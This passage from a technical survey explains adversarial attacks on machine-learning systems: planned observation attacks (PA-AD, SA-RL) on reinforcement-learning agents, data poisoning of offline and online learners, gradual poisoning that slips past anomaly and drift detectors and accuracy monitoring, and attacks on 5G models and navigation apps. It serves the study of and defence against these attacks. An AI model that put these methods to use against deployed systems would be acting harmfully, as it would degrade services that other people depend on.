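where $r_s$ is the share of attacks that immediately change the victim's action, $r_a$ is the share of steps attacked, and $r_l$ measures how far the victim's total reward has fallen. With $\alpha = 1$ this attacker cares only about changing actions with as few attacks as possible. Lower values give more weight to lasting damage.

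### Dividing the work between a director and an actor

Sun and colleagues designed a method called PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) to make the search smaller. Since a false observation does harm only through the action it produces, PA-AD plans over actions, of which an Atari agent has at most 18, and leaves the observations to a separate calculation. At each step:

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and picks an action that the victim should take.
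2. The actor, a fixed procedure, computes the false observation within the budget that pushes the victim hardest towards that action.
3. The victim acts on the false observation, and the director learns from the negative of the victim's reward.

For a victim that always takes its top-ranked action, the actor solves

$$\max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\| \le \epsilon} \Big[\pi(\hat{a}|\tilde{s}) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a|\tilde{s})\Big]$$

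where $\hat{a}$ is the director's choice. If the victim acts at random, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities. In most of the tests on undefended agents, the actor was a single application of the fast gradient sign method. PA-AD is thus a one-step attack whose target a planner chooses.

Two theorems support this division. The first shows that an attacker loses nothing by always pushing the victim as far as possible in the chosen direction. This is because if the action probabilities in one state move along a straight line, the victim's expected total rises all the way, falls all the way or stays the same, so the worst point is at an end of the line. The attacker therefore has to search only over directions. The second theorem shows that a director that solves its own decision problem perfectly, working with a perfect actor, produces the most damaging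 attack within the budget.

In practice, the actor's gradient calculation is approximate, the version for randomised victims replaces the exact objective with an easier one, and the director may learn a mediocre strategy.

The theorem described earlier, which guarantees that small changes in behaviour cause only small losses, also applies to attackers who plan ahead. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects its constant $\alpha$ to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 20,000 times the largest reward instead of about 19,800. The theorem's limit on losses remains far too loose to predict how much planning helps.

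### Atari games

Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD and SA-RL with four one-step attacks on undefended agents. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games for the seven Atari agents that were DQNs. The budget is on the same brightness scale as before.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Strongest one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
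| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD produced the lowest score in all seven games, and also in six tests on agents trained with another algorithm, A2C. The size of its lead depends partly on which one-step attack it is compared with. The oldest one, which makes the agent less likely to take the action it would normally choose, left the agent with −10 in Pong and 17,012 in RoadRunner. The strongest one-step attacks lowered these scores to −14 and 5,765. By planning ahead, PA-AD reduced both to the lowest possible score.

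Planning ahead gained the attacker almost nothing in Seaquest. PA-AD beat the best one-step attack by 33 points, but individual games varied by more than 800 points. Its lead was also small in Freeway and against the A2C agent in Pong, where the scores were −11 and −13.

SA-RL did about as much harm as random noise in all seven games, although in theory its best attack is as damaging as PA-AD's. Both methods had the same amount of training (5 million frames per DQN agent), but SA-RL had to find useful pixel patterns by trial and error, while PA-AD could compute them from the victim's network. The one-step attacks could do this too, and the best of them beat SA-RL in every Atari test, so in these games knowing the network helped attackers more than planning without it.

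All the budgets in the table are smaller than one brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image can store, and the one for Pong is about a twentieth of a step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a one-step attack with a full brightness step in a slightly different set-up, and it brought Pong to its lowest score, so planning could not have lowered the score further. Planning probably helps most when the budget is large enough to change some of the agent's decisions but too small to change nearly all of them.

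### Simulated robots

Planning without knowledge of the network worked better on simulated robots, which observe far fewer numbers. Sun and colleagues reported these average rewards over 50 runs:

| Robot | Numbers observed | Budget | No attack | Strongest one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
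| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Here SA-RL beat every one-step attack, and on HalfCheetah it also beat PA-AD. PA-AD had its largest lead over SA-RL on Ant, the robot with the most observations. Robust Sarsa, the strongest one-step attack, removed between 70% and 95% of the reward. The planning attacks did clearly more damage, but an evaluator who ran only robust Sarsa would still have seen that all four robots were badly vulnerable.

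SA-RL can miss the best attack even when the observation space is small. In MountainCar, where the agent observes two numbers, SA-RL reduced the reward to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45 with the same number of training steps, close to the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues attribute SA-RL's weaker result to the game's sparse rewards, which give an attacker little feedback while it explores.

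A more recent comparison found a smaller advantage for planning. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on two commercial four-legged robots in simulation. Its attack, STAR, takes the direction of each perturbation from the victim's gradient, but learns which parts of the observation to disturb most to lower the long-run reward. On the Aliengo robot, the average reward per step fell from 0.941 to 0.674 under the best one-step attack and to 0.622 under STAR. On the ANYmal robot, it fell from 1.141 to 0.782 and 0.714, respectively. (The paper reports larger percentage drops for ANYmal because it divides them by Aliengo's baseline.) On both robots, the one-step attack did about 84% as much damage as STAR.

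That figure may still overstate the benefit of planning. The nine alternatives to STAR were random noise and eight variants of gradient attacks designed for classifiers. None used value estimates, although the strongest one-step attack on all four of the earlier robots did. The comparison also left out SA-RL and PA-AD, so it doesn't show how STAR ranks among attacks that plan ahead.

### What a planner has to know and learn

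The methods need different kinds of access to the victim:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based one-step attack | The victim's network | None |
| Robust Sarsa (one-step) | The victim's network and observations of its behaviour | Learns value estimates |
| SA-RL | The true states and the victim's rewards, with repeated chances to attack | Millions of steps |
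| PA-AD | The same as SA-RL, plus the victim's network | Millions of steps |
| Exact planning | A full model of the environment and the victim's policy | None, but feasible only for small or linear problems |

PA-AD is most practical for someone who is testing their own agent and has access to its network. An outsider could compute the perturbations on a substitute agent, but the optimality theorem would no longer apply. SA-RL doesn't require access to the network, but the attacker has to train against the victim. Training for 5 million Atari frames would take at least 23 hours at 60 frames a second, and the victim's owner would have to leave the policy unchanged throughout. An attacker with a good simulator and a copy of the agent could do the same training in private.

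Training a single attacker takes little computing time. On a 2018-generation graphics card, Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD against the Walker robot in about an hour and a half and SA-RL in just under two hours. Finding training settings that work takes much longer. They tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker, whose normal reward is 4,472. Most SA-RL attackers left the robot with a reward between 4,000 and 4,500. Only one brought it below 2,000, compared with about a fifth of the PA-AD attackers. This is partly because PA-AD starts out roughly as strong as a one-step attack, since it pushes the victim's behaviour as far as it can right from the start of training, whereas SA-RL starts out like random noise.

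In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were often ineffective against another. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The damage a learned planner does in a test is therefore only a lower bound on the damage planning could do. If that damage is small, the search may have missed stronger attackers, and the agent may not be robust.

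## How does a one-step attack work while the model is still learning?

Because poisoned data has no effect until the model trains on it, an attacker who counts only present harm has no reason to alter anything. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, express the delay as a derivative. If $w_t$ is the model after $t$ updates, $F$ the attacker's objective and $x_i$ the data point that the learner uses in update $i+1$, then

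$$\frac{\partial F(w_t)}{\partial x_i} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \ge t$$

Researchers usually call a poisoner who looks only one update ahead "greedy". In some tests, greedy attackers did almost as well as attackers who knew all the future data, and in others they did hardly better than no attack. Much of the difference comes from how heavily the attacker weights the harm at the next update.

### Poisoning a fixed training set

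Many models train once, on a fixed collection of data. An attacker usually can't access an existing database but may be able to supply new data, as *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) points out. For example, security companies collect malware from public websites and decoy machines, and anyone can send malware to either.

This attacker moves once, before training starts, and faces two nested problems. The learner will choose the parameters $\theta$ that best fit whatever data it receives. The attacker chooses the data $D'$ whose best fit does the most harm $H$:

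$$\max_{D'} \; H\big(\theta^*(D')\big), \quad \text{where } \theta^*(D') = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, D')$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, and $D'$ may differ from the clean data only within the attacker's budget. Suppose the learner's estimate is the average of ten measurements, all 0, and the attacker can raise one of them by up to 5. The solution to the inner problem is the average, so the attacker can calculate directly that raising one measurement by 5 will raise the estimate by 0.5. With a deep network, solving the inner problem takes an entire training run, which the attacker would have to repeat for every candidate $D'$.

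*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes one shortcut, called gradient matching. The attacker picks poisoned data that pushes the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training towards the attacker's preferred model would. The attacker then considers only the next update instead of the full training run, much as a one-step attacker considers only the next step. The paper studies agents that plan with a learned model of how their surroundings behave, where small errors can grow into large ones over a long plan.

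An attacker who alters a fixed dataset can also be short-sighted, by choosing each change without considering the rest of the data. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the usual attack on agents that learn from a fixed record of past experience. In this attack, which the paper calls "local greedy", the attacker selects the examples where the agent's value estimates are furthest off, then alters each one separately under the same limit. Suppose each unit of change does 3 units of harm in one example and 1 in another, and the squares of the two changes can add up to at most 2. Changing both by 1 does 4 units of harm, while changing the first by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 does about 4.47 within the same total limit.

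### Steering a learner one update at a time

When a model keeps updating on new data, the attacker acts again and again, and the order of the data matters. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a control problem, like steering a ship. At step $t$ the attacker sees the current model $\theta_t$ and the incoming data point $z_t$, replaces the data point with $a_t$, and the learner updates to $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$. The attacker wants to keep the total cost low:

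$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\, g_{\text{change}}(z_t, a_t) + \lambda\, g_{\text{harm}}(\theta_t) \,\big]$$

The first term is the penalty for altering the data. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is high when the model is far from what the attacker wants.

A learner with a single parameter is enough to show what foresight is worth. Suppose it keeps an estimate $\theta$ and moves it one tenth of the way towards each new data point. The clean data points are all 0, and the attacker wants the estimate to be 1. At every step the attacker pays the squared distance of the estimate from 1, plus the squared change to the data:

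$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\theta_t + 0.1\,a_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = (1-\theta_t)^2 + a_t^2$$

Without an attack, the estimate stays at 0 and the cost is 1 per step. An attacker who minimises only the current step's cost also has a cost of 1 per step, because $\theta_t$ is already fixed and leaving the data alone minimises $a_t^2$.

An attacker who looks one update ahead minimises $a_t^2 + (1-\theta_{t+1})^2$. Raising $a_t$ moves the next estimate by a tenth as much, so setting the derivative to zero gives

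$$a_t = 0.1\,(1-\theta_{t+1})$$

Once the estimate has settled, it equals the data that the learner keeps receiving, so $\theta = a$. Then $a = 0.1(1-a)$, which gives $a = 1/11$, and the cost per step is

$$\Big(\frac{10}{11}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{11}\Big)^2 = \frac{101}{121} \approx 0.83$$

An attacker who plans for the long run knows from the start that the estimate will settle at whatever value they keep sending. They therefore choose $a = 1/2$, which minimises $(1-a)^2 + a^2$ and gives a loss of 0.5 per step.

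The one-step attacker does worse because they count only each alteration's effect on the next estimate. A data point contributes 0.1 of its value to that estimate, 0.09 to the one after, then 0.081 and so on, and these contributions add up to 1. The attacker can correct for the omission by multiplying the next update's harm by 10. The condition then becomes $a_t = 1-\theta_{t+1}$, the estimate settles at 1/2, and the cost falls to 0.5, the same as with long-run planning.

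With no such correction, the result depends on how fast the learner moves. If it goes a fraction $\eta$ of the way to each data point, the uncorrected one-step attacker pays $(1+\eta^2)/(1+\eta)^2$ per step:

| Fraction moved at each update | Cost, one update ahead | Cost, long-run plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Planning also changes how an attack begins. If the estimate starts at 0 and the attacker values all future steps equally, the best first move is to send about 0.69. The attacker's loss on that step is 1.48, higher than if it had left the data alone. The planner's loss stays above 1 for each of the first four steps, and it is ahead in total only after ten.

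### Two studies with opposite results

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard compared a greedy attacker with two that look further ahead. All three know the learner's update rule and current model, but not the future data. The planning attacker uses past data to generate plausible future data, works out the best alterations for a fixed number of updates, makes the first one and then plans again. The learning attacker trains a policy by reinforcement learning on 1,000 earlier data points and then uses it unchanged. A fourth, clairvoyant attacker knows the whole data stream in advance, and its results show roughly how well any attacker could do.

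In the first test, the learner sorts numbers into two clusters whose true centres are −1 and +1. Its estimates of the centres start at −2 and +2. The attacker wants to move them to −3 and +3, but the clean data pulls them toward the true centres. The learning rate is 0.01 and the attack lasts 500 updates.

| Attacker | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planning | 1,265 |
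| Learning | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker achieved 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's saving, while the other two achieved more than 99%. The greedy attacker's alterations were too small to move the centres to their targets. The planning attacker made large alterations early on, accepting the penalty for them, and later needed only small ones to hold the centres in place.

Another ten tests used real datasets, half with the same kind of clustering and half with logistic regression, a simple classifier. In all ten, the greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one in the seven tests where it looked 80 updates ahead. In the other three, a limit on computing time cut its horizon to 20 updates, and the learning attacker beat it. For comparison, a data point would have 18% of its eventual effect on the one-parameter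 learner with a learning rate of 0.01 within 20 updates, and 55% within 80.

It isn't entirely clear what the greedy attacker did in these tests. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard define it as minimising the current step's cost, but the harm term in their general formula depends only on the current model, which the current alteration cannot affect. An attacker who followed that formula would change nothing and score the same as no attack. The reported scores are a little better than that, and the paper describes the greedy attacker as perturbing each point slightly. For clustering, the cost formula given with the experiments measures harm after the update, so the attacker did look one update ahead. For logistic regression, the formula again uses the current model, but the code probably used the updated one, since the attack had some effect. Nothing in the paper suggests that the greedy attacker gave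 the next update extra weight to stand in for later ones. Without that weight, and with a learning rate of 0.01, it would ignore about 99% of an alteration's effect in a learner like the one above.

*Attacks on Online Learners* supplies the missing weight and gets nearly the opposite result. In its set-up, a "teacher" model labels a stream of inputs and a "student" learns from the labels. The attacker shifts each label part of the way towards the answer that a third model, the attacker's target, would give. A number $C$ sets the price of doing so. For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the best long-run attack moves the student a fraction

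$$d = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

of the way from the teacher to the target. When $C = 1$ the student ends up halfway, as in the one-parameter example. If the target reverses every label, halfway is also the tipping point. With $C$ just above 1 the student still classifies everything correctly, and with $C$ just below 1 it gets everything wrong.

The greedy attacker in this study minimises the penalty for the current alteration plus $\tilde{\gamma}$ times the harm after the next update. Setting $\tilde{\gamma} = D/\eta$, where $D$ is the number of features and $\eta$ the learning rate, makes the greedy attack optimal in the long run when batches are very large. The main experiments use $D = 10$ and $\eta = 0.2$, which gives a weight of 50. This weight plays the same role as the factor of 10 in the example.

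Greedy attacks work better still when data arrives in small batches. If all labels in a batch of $P$ examples shift by the same proportion, the average student ends up at

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

At $C = 1$, the attacker moves the student 50% of the way to the target with very large batches, 55% with batches of ten and 75% with single examples. Over the same range, the average alteration falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With one example at a time, the attacker can make large changes to the inputs that move the student a lot and smaller changes to the rest. An attacker who can choose a separate shift for each label gets the same benefit in large batches. Clean data that the attacker can't touch weakens the attack. If the attacker reaches only a tenth of each large batch and doesn't allow for the clean remainder, the effect is the same as multiplying $C$ by ten, so at $C = 1$ the student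 moves only 9% of the way.

The study then compared four attackers against three kinds of student, using streams of 100,000 examples presented one at a time. Shifting every label by the same amount worked worst, as expected. The greedy attack came a close second to the clairvoyant one. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning needed longer streams and more computing because it had to discover by trial and error how the student learns. For the most complex student, a two-layer neural network, the clairvoyant calculation was infeasible, so it is unknown how close the greedy attack came to the best possible. Greedy attacks also made classifiers of handwritten digits and of cat and dog photographs fail abruptly above a critical strength, but those tests included no planning attacker.

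The two studies differ in more than the weight. One attacker alters inputs and the other alters labels. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard count costs from the first update, while *Attacks on Online Learners* measures only the last 1,000 steps, when the student has settled. Still, the worked example shows that the weight alone can produce a gap of this kind.

The greedy attacker also has to find the right weight, which takes some planning. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, the attacker does this before the attack by simulating the long-run cost on past data. For one image classifier, this took so long that the study reports only a single run.

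### When one update is nearly enough

If the learner largely replaces its old estimate at each update, planning ahead gains the attacker little, and even an unweighted greedy attack does well. With a slower learner, a weighted greedy attack can come close to the optimum if an alteration's later effects are a roughly constant multiple of its first effect. The attacker also needs enough time for the model to settle, and a learner that doesn't react to the attack.

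Wang and Chaudhuri show how the multiple can vary. Their attacker knows the whole stream of 400 examples and may alter a limited number of them. The best ones to alter depend on the attacker's goal and the learning rate. If the attacker cares only about the final classifier and the learning rate is constant or falls slowly, they are near the end of the stream. In the one-parameter learner, for instance, the last ten data points make up 65% of the final estimate. If the learning rate falls quickly, the best examples to alter are near the start, because those updates are the largest. A single fixed weight would undervalue the early examples or overvalue the late ones.

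When every intermediate classifier counts as well as the final one, the strongest attack overall was Wang and Chaudhuri's Teach-and-Reinforce. It can use part of its budget on the first examples to teach the learner something wrong, and it spreads the rest evenly over the stream to maintain the error. In tests on four datasets, including digits and spam, learners whose learning rates fell quickly were the most vulnerable. Attacks that ignored the order of the data did worse than the best online attack. One of the three online attacks picks the examples to alter one by one but calculates each one's effect on all later classifiers, so it is greedy in a different sense from the other attacks in this section.

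A greedy attack is also easy to notice when someone monitors the model's accuracy, because it lowers accuracy a little at every update and gives the monitor time to step in. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who instead spends many updates making the model sensitive to one particular batch of data, without an obvious loss of accuracy. When that batch arrived in a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a single update lowered accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. The final batch was clean, so inspecting it for altered images would have turned up nothing. A greedy attacker would never choose the build-up phase, because no single update in it does enough harm to justify the effort.

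### Raising the temperature slowly

Regular retraining gives an attacker another reason to be patient. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that watches traffic on an internet backbone for floods meant to knock a victim offline. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic, and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them. An attacker who plans a flood along some route first adds junk traffic to increase the variation there, so the retrained detector treats large swings on that route as normal.

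The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it flagged as anomalous. An attacker who plans only one retraining ahead puts all the junk into a single week. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier paper by the same group, reports tests on data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector missed 4% of floods when it had trained on clean data. Adding 10% to the traffic on the poisoned links for a week raised this to 24%.

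The gradual version, called Boiling Frog, starts with a little junk traffic and adds more each week. Each retraining makes the detector slightly more tolerant, so the next, larger dose is less likely to stand out and be removed. With traffic growing by 5% a week over three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection. If the growth compounds, that is about 16% more traffic by the end, so part of the improvement over the one-week attack may come from the added volume rather than the gradual increase. But *ANTIDOTE* also reports that gradual poisoning can raise the miss rate as high as the one-week attacks do with far less junk, though it takes longer.

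Gradual poisoning doesn't work against every detector. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives the optimal attack on a detector that flags data too far from a moving average. An unconstrained attacker succeeds, but the attack becomes arbitrarily difficult under some limits on how much of the traffic the attacker controls or how many false alarms the detector may raise. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested neural-network detectors that protect industrial control systems and keep training on new data, and found them harder to poison than models in other fields.

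*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) treats the contest between attacker and learner as a game. A model learns a long series of tasks, and an attacker who knows its current state poisons some of them. The attacker has a fixed budget for each poisoned task and can't carry unused budget over to a later one. Within a task, they can shift the data in one direction or make it more variable. If they add variability, an approximately optimal attack adds all of it along the direction in which the data most influences the model. The paper also distinguishes attackers who poison only a fixed number of tasks, however long training continues, from those who keep attacking as the series grows.

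Attackers may also target drift detectors, which alert a model's owner when the data has changed. Malware evolves, so some systems pair their classifier with a separate detector of this kind. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on these detectors. Results about poisoned classifiers may not apply to them, because detectors serve a different purpose and use different techniques.

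## What can an attacker do who sees only their own device?

Most of the poisoners described so far can watch the learner's current model as they work. The attacker whom Apruzzese and colleagues call myopic can watch only their own phone. They can make it behave oddly and add more phones, but they have to guess which behavior will disrupt a model somewhere in the network, and they don't find out whether they guessed right.

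### From the phone to the model and back

A 5G network connects user devices, such as phones, sensors and cars, to services on the internet. Each device communicates by radio with a base station, which forwards its data to the operator's core network. Anyone with a valid subscription can usually join. The operator signs service agreements that set the quality it must deliver and the penalties for falling short. Older agreements mostly covered the availability of the whole network, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect 5G agreements to cover individual customers and services.

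Suppose the operator uses a model to decide which connections deserve priority. A customer's data then goes through five stages:

1. The phone exchanges packets with the network, which records them as raw data $x$.
2. The operator's software turns the record into features $F_x$, such as the number of bytes sent.
3. The model $M$ makes a prediction $M(F_x)$, for example that a person is browsing and not that an app is checking for updates.
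4. A network function $N$ combines the prediction with other information $I$, such as the activity of other devices, and divides up the capacity.
5. Every device in the area experiences the result, including the attacker's.

The network function and the network's overall response both stand between the attacker and the model's output. Suppose the attacker pads their traffic with junk and the next download is slow. The model may have given the phone a lower priority, or a hundred people nearby may have started watching videos. To learn from the response, the attacker would have to know that it reflected the model's prediction and nothing else:

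$$N\big(M(F_x), I\big) = M(F_x)$$

Apruzzese and colleagues consider this hard to establish without access to the network. They dismiss as unfeasible the case of an attacker who owns every device on the network and could also learn from the response.

Apruzzese and colleagues assert that the response is too complex to use, but they don't test this, and a patient attacker might do better than they allow. Suppose junk traffic slows downloads by 2% on average, while download speeds ordinarily vary by 20%. Comparing 800 downloads with junk and 800 without would be enough to detect the difference, and a script could run them in 27 hours at one a minute. In practice it would take longer, because speeds a minute apart tend to be similar. Someone who did this would be a black-box attacker with a very noisy view of the output, and no longer myopic in Apruzzese and colleagues' sense.

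### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

The attacker wants to harm the network's owner through the model. Poor service can breach service agreements, and even poor service on the attacker's own phone may justify a complaint to the regulator. *A Brief Survey of Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) Security* (2023) describes an attack in which a device manipulates the traffic-steering model so that the device's own connection keeps switching between cells.

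The attacker knows some of the features that the model uses, perhaps from technical reports or scientific papers. They don't know the model, its training data or the network function. But they have full control of the device, so they can use an app in an unusual way, modify an open-source app, or tamper with the operating system or hardware. Tampering may require breaking the phone's own protections, but an attacker who has learned to do this can repeat it on every phone of the same brand. The attacker can't change the data once the network has recorded it.

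The myopic attacker can't calculate or observe how much harm a change would do, so their strategy is to guess.

To describe what a guess can reach, Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish four sets of features. Let $F$ be the features that the model uses, $K$ those that the attacker knows, $C$ those that they can deliberately change, and $A$ those that their change in fact affects. Then

$$C \subseteq K \subseteq F, \qquad C \subseteq A \subseteq F$$

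The set $A$ can include features the attacker doesn't know about. The table shows the four sets for some of the models that Apruzzese and colleagues attacked.

| Model's task | Uses ($F$) | Attacker knows ($K$) | Can deliberately change ($C$) | Change affects ($A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise connections | 13 features of a connection record | Addresses, ports, duration, packets, bytes | Packets, bytes | Packets, bytes, duration, bytes in each direction |
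| Predict signal quality from past reports | The last 30 reports | Some past reports | The latest report | At most one report in 30 |
| Share out transmission power | Positions of 20 devices | Their own position | Their own position | Their own position |
| Assign devices to service classes | 8 features, mostly network settings | All 8 | Day and hour | Day and hour |

An attacker who knows which features the model uses may still be unable to change them. In the last row, the attacker can infer the whole feature list from a published paper but can choose only when to connect. Even an attacker who can change a feature may be unable to predict the effect. In the third row, the attacker can report any position they like, but the power each device receives also depends on 19 positions they can't see.

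### Why this attacker can't test a guess

The usual names for attackers refer to a box, which is the model itself. For the myopic attacker the box is the entire network.

| Attacker | Knows | Sees the model's output | Can optimise the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model and its features | Yes | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some features | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| No-box | The features and training data | No | Yes, on a copy |
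| Myopic | Some features | No | No |

By this measure, the myopic attacker knows more than a black-box attacker, but has neither the model's output nor the data to build a copy. Attacks on physical objects also differ from myopic attacks. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the sign and can't edit the camera's image of it, but researchers who study such attacks usually assume that the attacker can see how the model classifies the sign.

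Apruzzese and colleagues also compare their attacker with a much stronger one from cryptography, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed in 1983 for analysing security protocols. In the standard version, the Dolev–Yao attacker controls the channel and can read, block, alter or forge any message, but can't break the encryption. Apruzzese and colleagues describe this attacker slightly differently, as controlling both ends of the channel. The myopic attacker is far weaker on either description, since they control only one end and can't interfere with anyone else's messages.

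Protections against a Dolev–Yao attacker are nevertheless little help here, because encryption and authentication can show that a message came unaltered from a subscriber's phone, but not that the position it reports is true.

### Simulating the attack on recorded data

When Apruzzese and colleagues did their study, no 5G equipment that used machine learning was available for research, and attacking a working network would have been unethical. Data they generated themselves might have favoured their attack, so they used public datasets. Because these were already recorded, the researchers could not make a phone in them send more bytes.

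Researchers could edit the features instead, for example by raising the total number of bytes from 3,000 to 5,000. But if they left the bytes sent and received at 1,000 and 2,000, no phone could produce the resulting record. Apruzzese and colleagues edit the raw data from which the features are computed. They add bytes to the recorded packets and recompute all the features, so every feature that depends on the added bytes changes too.

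Such an edit is equivalent to a change on a real phone only if it meets three conditions. The attacker must be able to make the change, every value that depends on it must change too, and the result must stay within the system's limits. For example, they say a TCP packet can carry at most 1,500 bytes. For the model that prioritises connections, they added up to 300 random bytes to each packet from six devices. They then corrected the checksums, which reveal damaged packets, and discarded any packets that were still inconsistent.

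The full method has six steps:

1. Edit part of the raw dataset to create the attacker's data.
2. Extract features from the original and the edited data in the same way.
3. Split the original features into a training set and a validation set.
4. Train the model on the training set.
5. Measure its performance on the validation set.
6. Attack the model. For an attack at the inference stage, test it on the edited data. For an attack at the training stage, retrain it with the edited data included and test it again on the validation set.

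Recorded traffic doesn't change in response to an attack. A website's recorded replies, for example, are still replies to the original packets. Apruzzese and colleagues expect padding to change such replies only slightly, which seems reasonable, but an alteration that provoked a stronger reaction would have to be tested in a simulator or on a live network. The data may also come from a different kind of network than the operator's. The connection records were collected on a university campus in 2013, so tests on them can show that a type of model is fragile, but not that a particular operator's model is.

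Because the attacker is guessing, Apruzzese and colleagues try a range of guesses. In several tests they raise a feature by seven amounts, from 0.1 to 10 times its standard deviation. The worst result shows what a lucky attacker could do. If one amount lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points and the other six had no effect, an attacker who picked one at random would lower it by 3 points on average. Trying again wouldn't help a myopic attacker as it would a black-box attacker, because the myopic attacker can't tell which attempt worked, but they could use a different amount on each of seven phones.

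### A cart of phones in Berlin

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a red handcart full of phones moving through nearly empty streets in Berlin. On Google Maps, the streets turned from green to red. The walk had taken place the previous summer, according to The Next Web. In an interview for Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert said he had borrowed or rented 99 phones for a day, each with its own Google account and SIM card. The idea came from a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps had shown a huge traffic jam although there wasn't a car nearby.

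Weckert's cart fits much of the threat model. He used only devices he controlled and didn't break into anything. He had a rough idea of two relevant features, the number of phones on a street and their speed, and could change both. Google also had information he couldn't control. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) mentions historical traffic patterns, data from local governments and drivers' incident reports.

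Unlike the myopic attacker, Weckert could check the map to see whether his attack was working. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, he found that the cart had no effect when it stood still and that it often had to go up and down the same street. Without the map, he might have parked the cart and never known that it had no effect. The feedback was slow, though, as Deseret News reports that the jam appeared after about an hour.

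On an empty street, Weckert owned every device, a condition that Apruzzese and colleagues dismissed as unfeasible for a whole network. The map therefore showed the response to his phones and almost nothing else. Weckert also found that when a car using Google Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map. That single car was enough to bring back the outside information $I$.

It isn't clear that the cart fooled a machine-learning model. According to Lau, Google works out current traffic from the combined locations of people's phones and uses machine learning to predict traffic later in a journey, so the red line may have come from a simple calculation of average speed. The false jam could still have distorted the forecasts that Google uses to choose routes, since live traffic is one of their inputs. Google's documentation for a road-data product says that AI combines several sources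 to determine current conditions, but the map may have worked differently in 2019.

The harm would also have fallen on different people. Drivers might have taken needless detours, but Google owed them no penalty under a service agreement.

The main evidence for the stunt is Weckert's own account and video, though Google's response treated it as real and Android Authority reports that others repeated it, once with as few as 20 phones. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, rate the method as low in skill but high in cost, because it takes so many phones. They are more worried about software that imitates hundreds of phones and can run from anywhere. (By "poisoning" they mainly mean false live data, not tampering with training data.)

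Researchers had already used simulated drivers against Waze, a navigation app that Google owns. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, 2014) describes "bot drivers" that faked traffic jams and changed the routes Waze recommended. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) reports that false congestion appeared on Waze after five minutes and lasted for the rest of the test, but didn't show up on Google Maps.

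An attacker with a single account may achieve very little. The Daily Herald's *A man walked down a street with 99 phones in a wagon* describes a Maryland resident who reported false accidents on Waze every rush hour to keep commuters out of his neighbourhood. He said the reports did little and stopped appearing on the map within two weeks, and Waze eventually removed him.

### Is this just unusual use?

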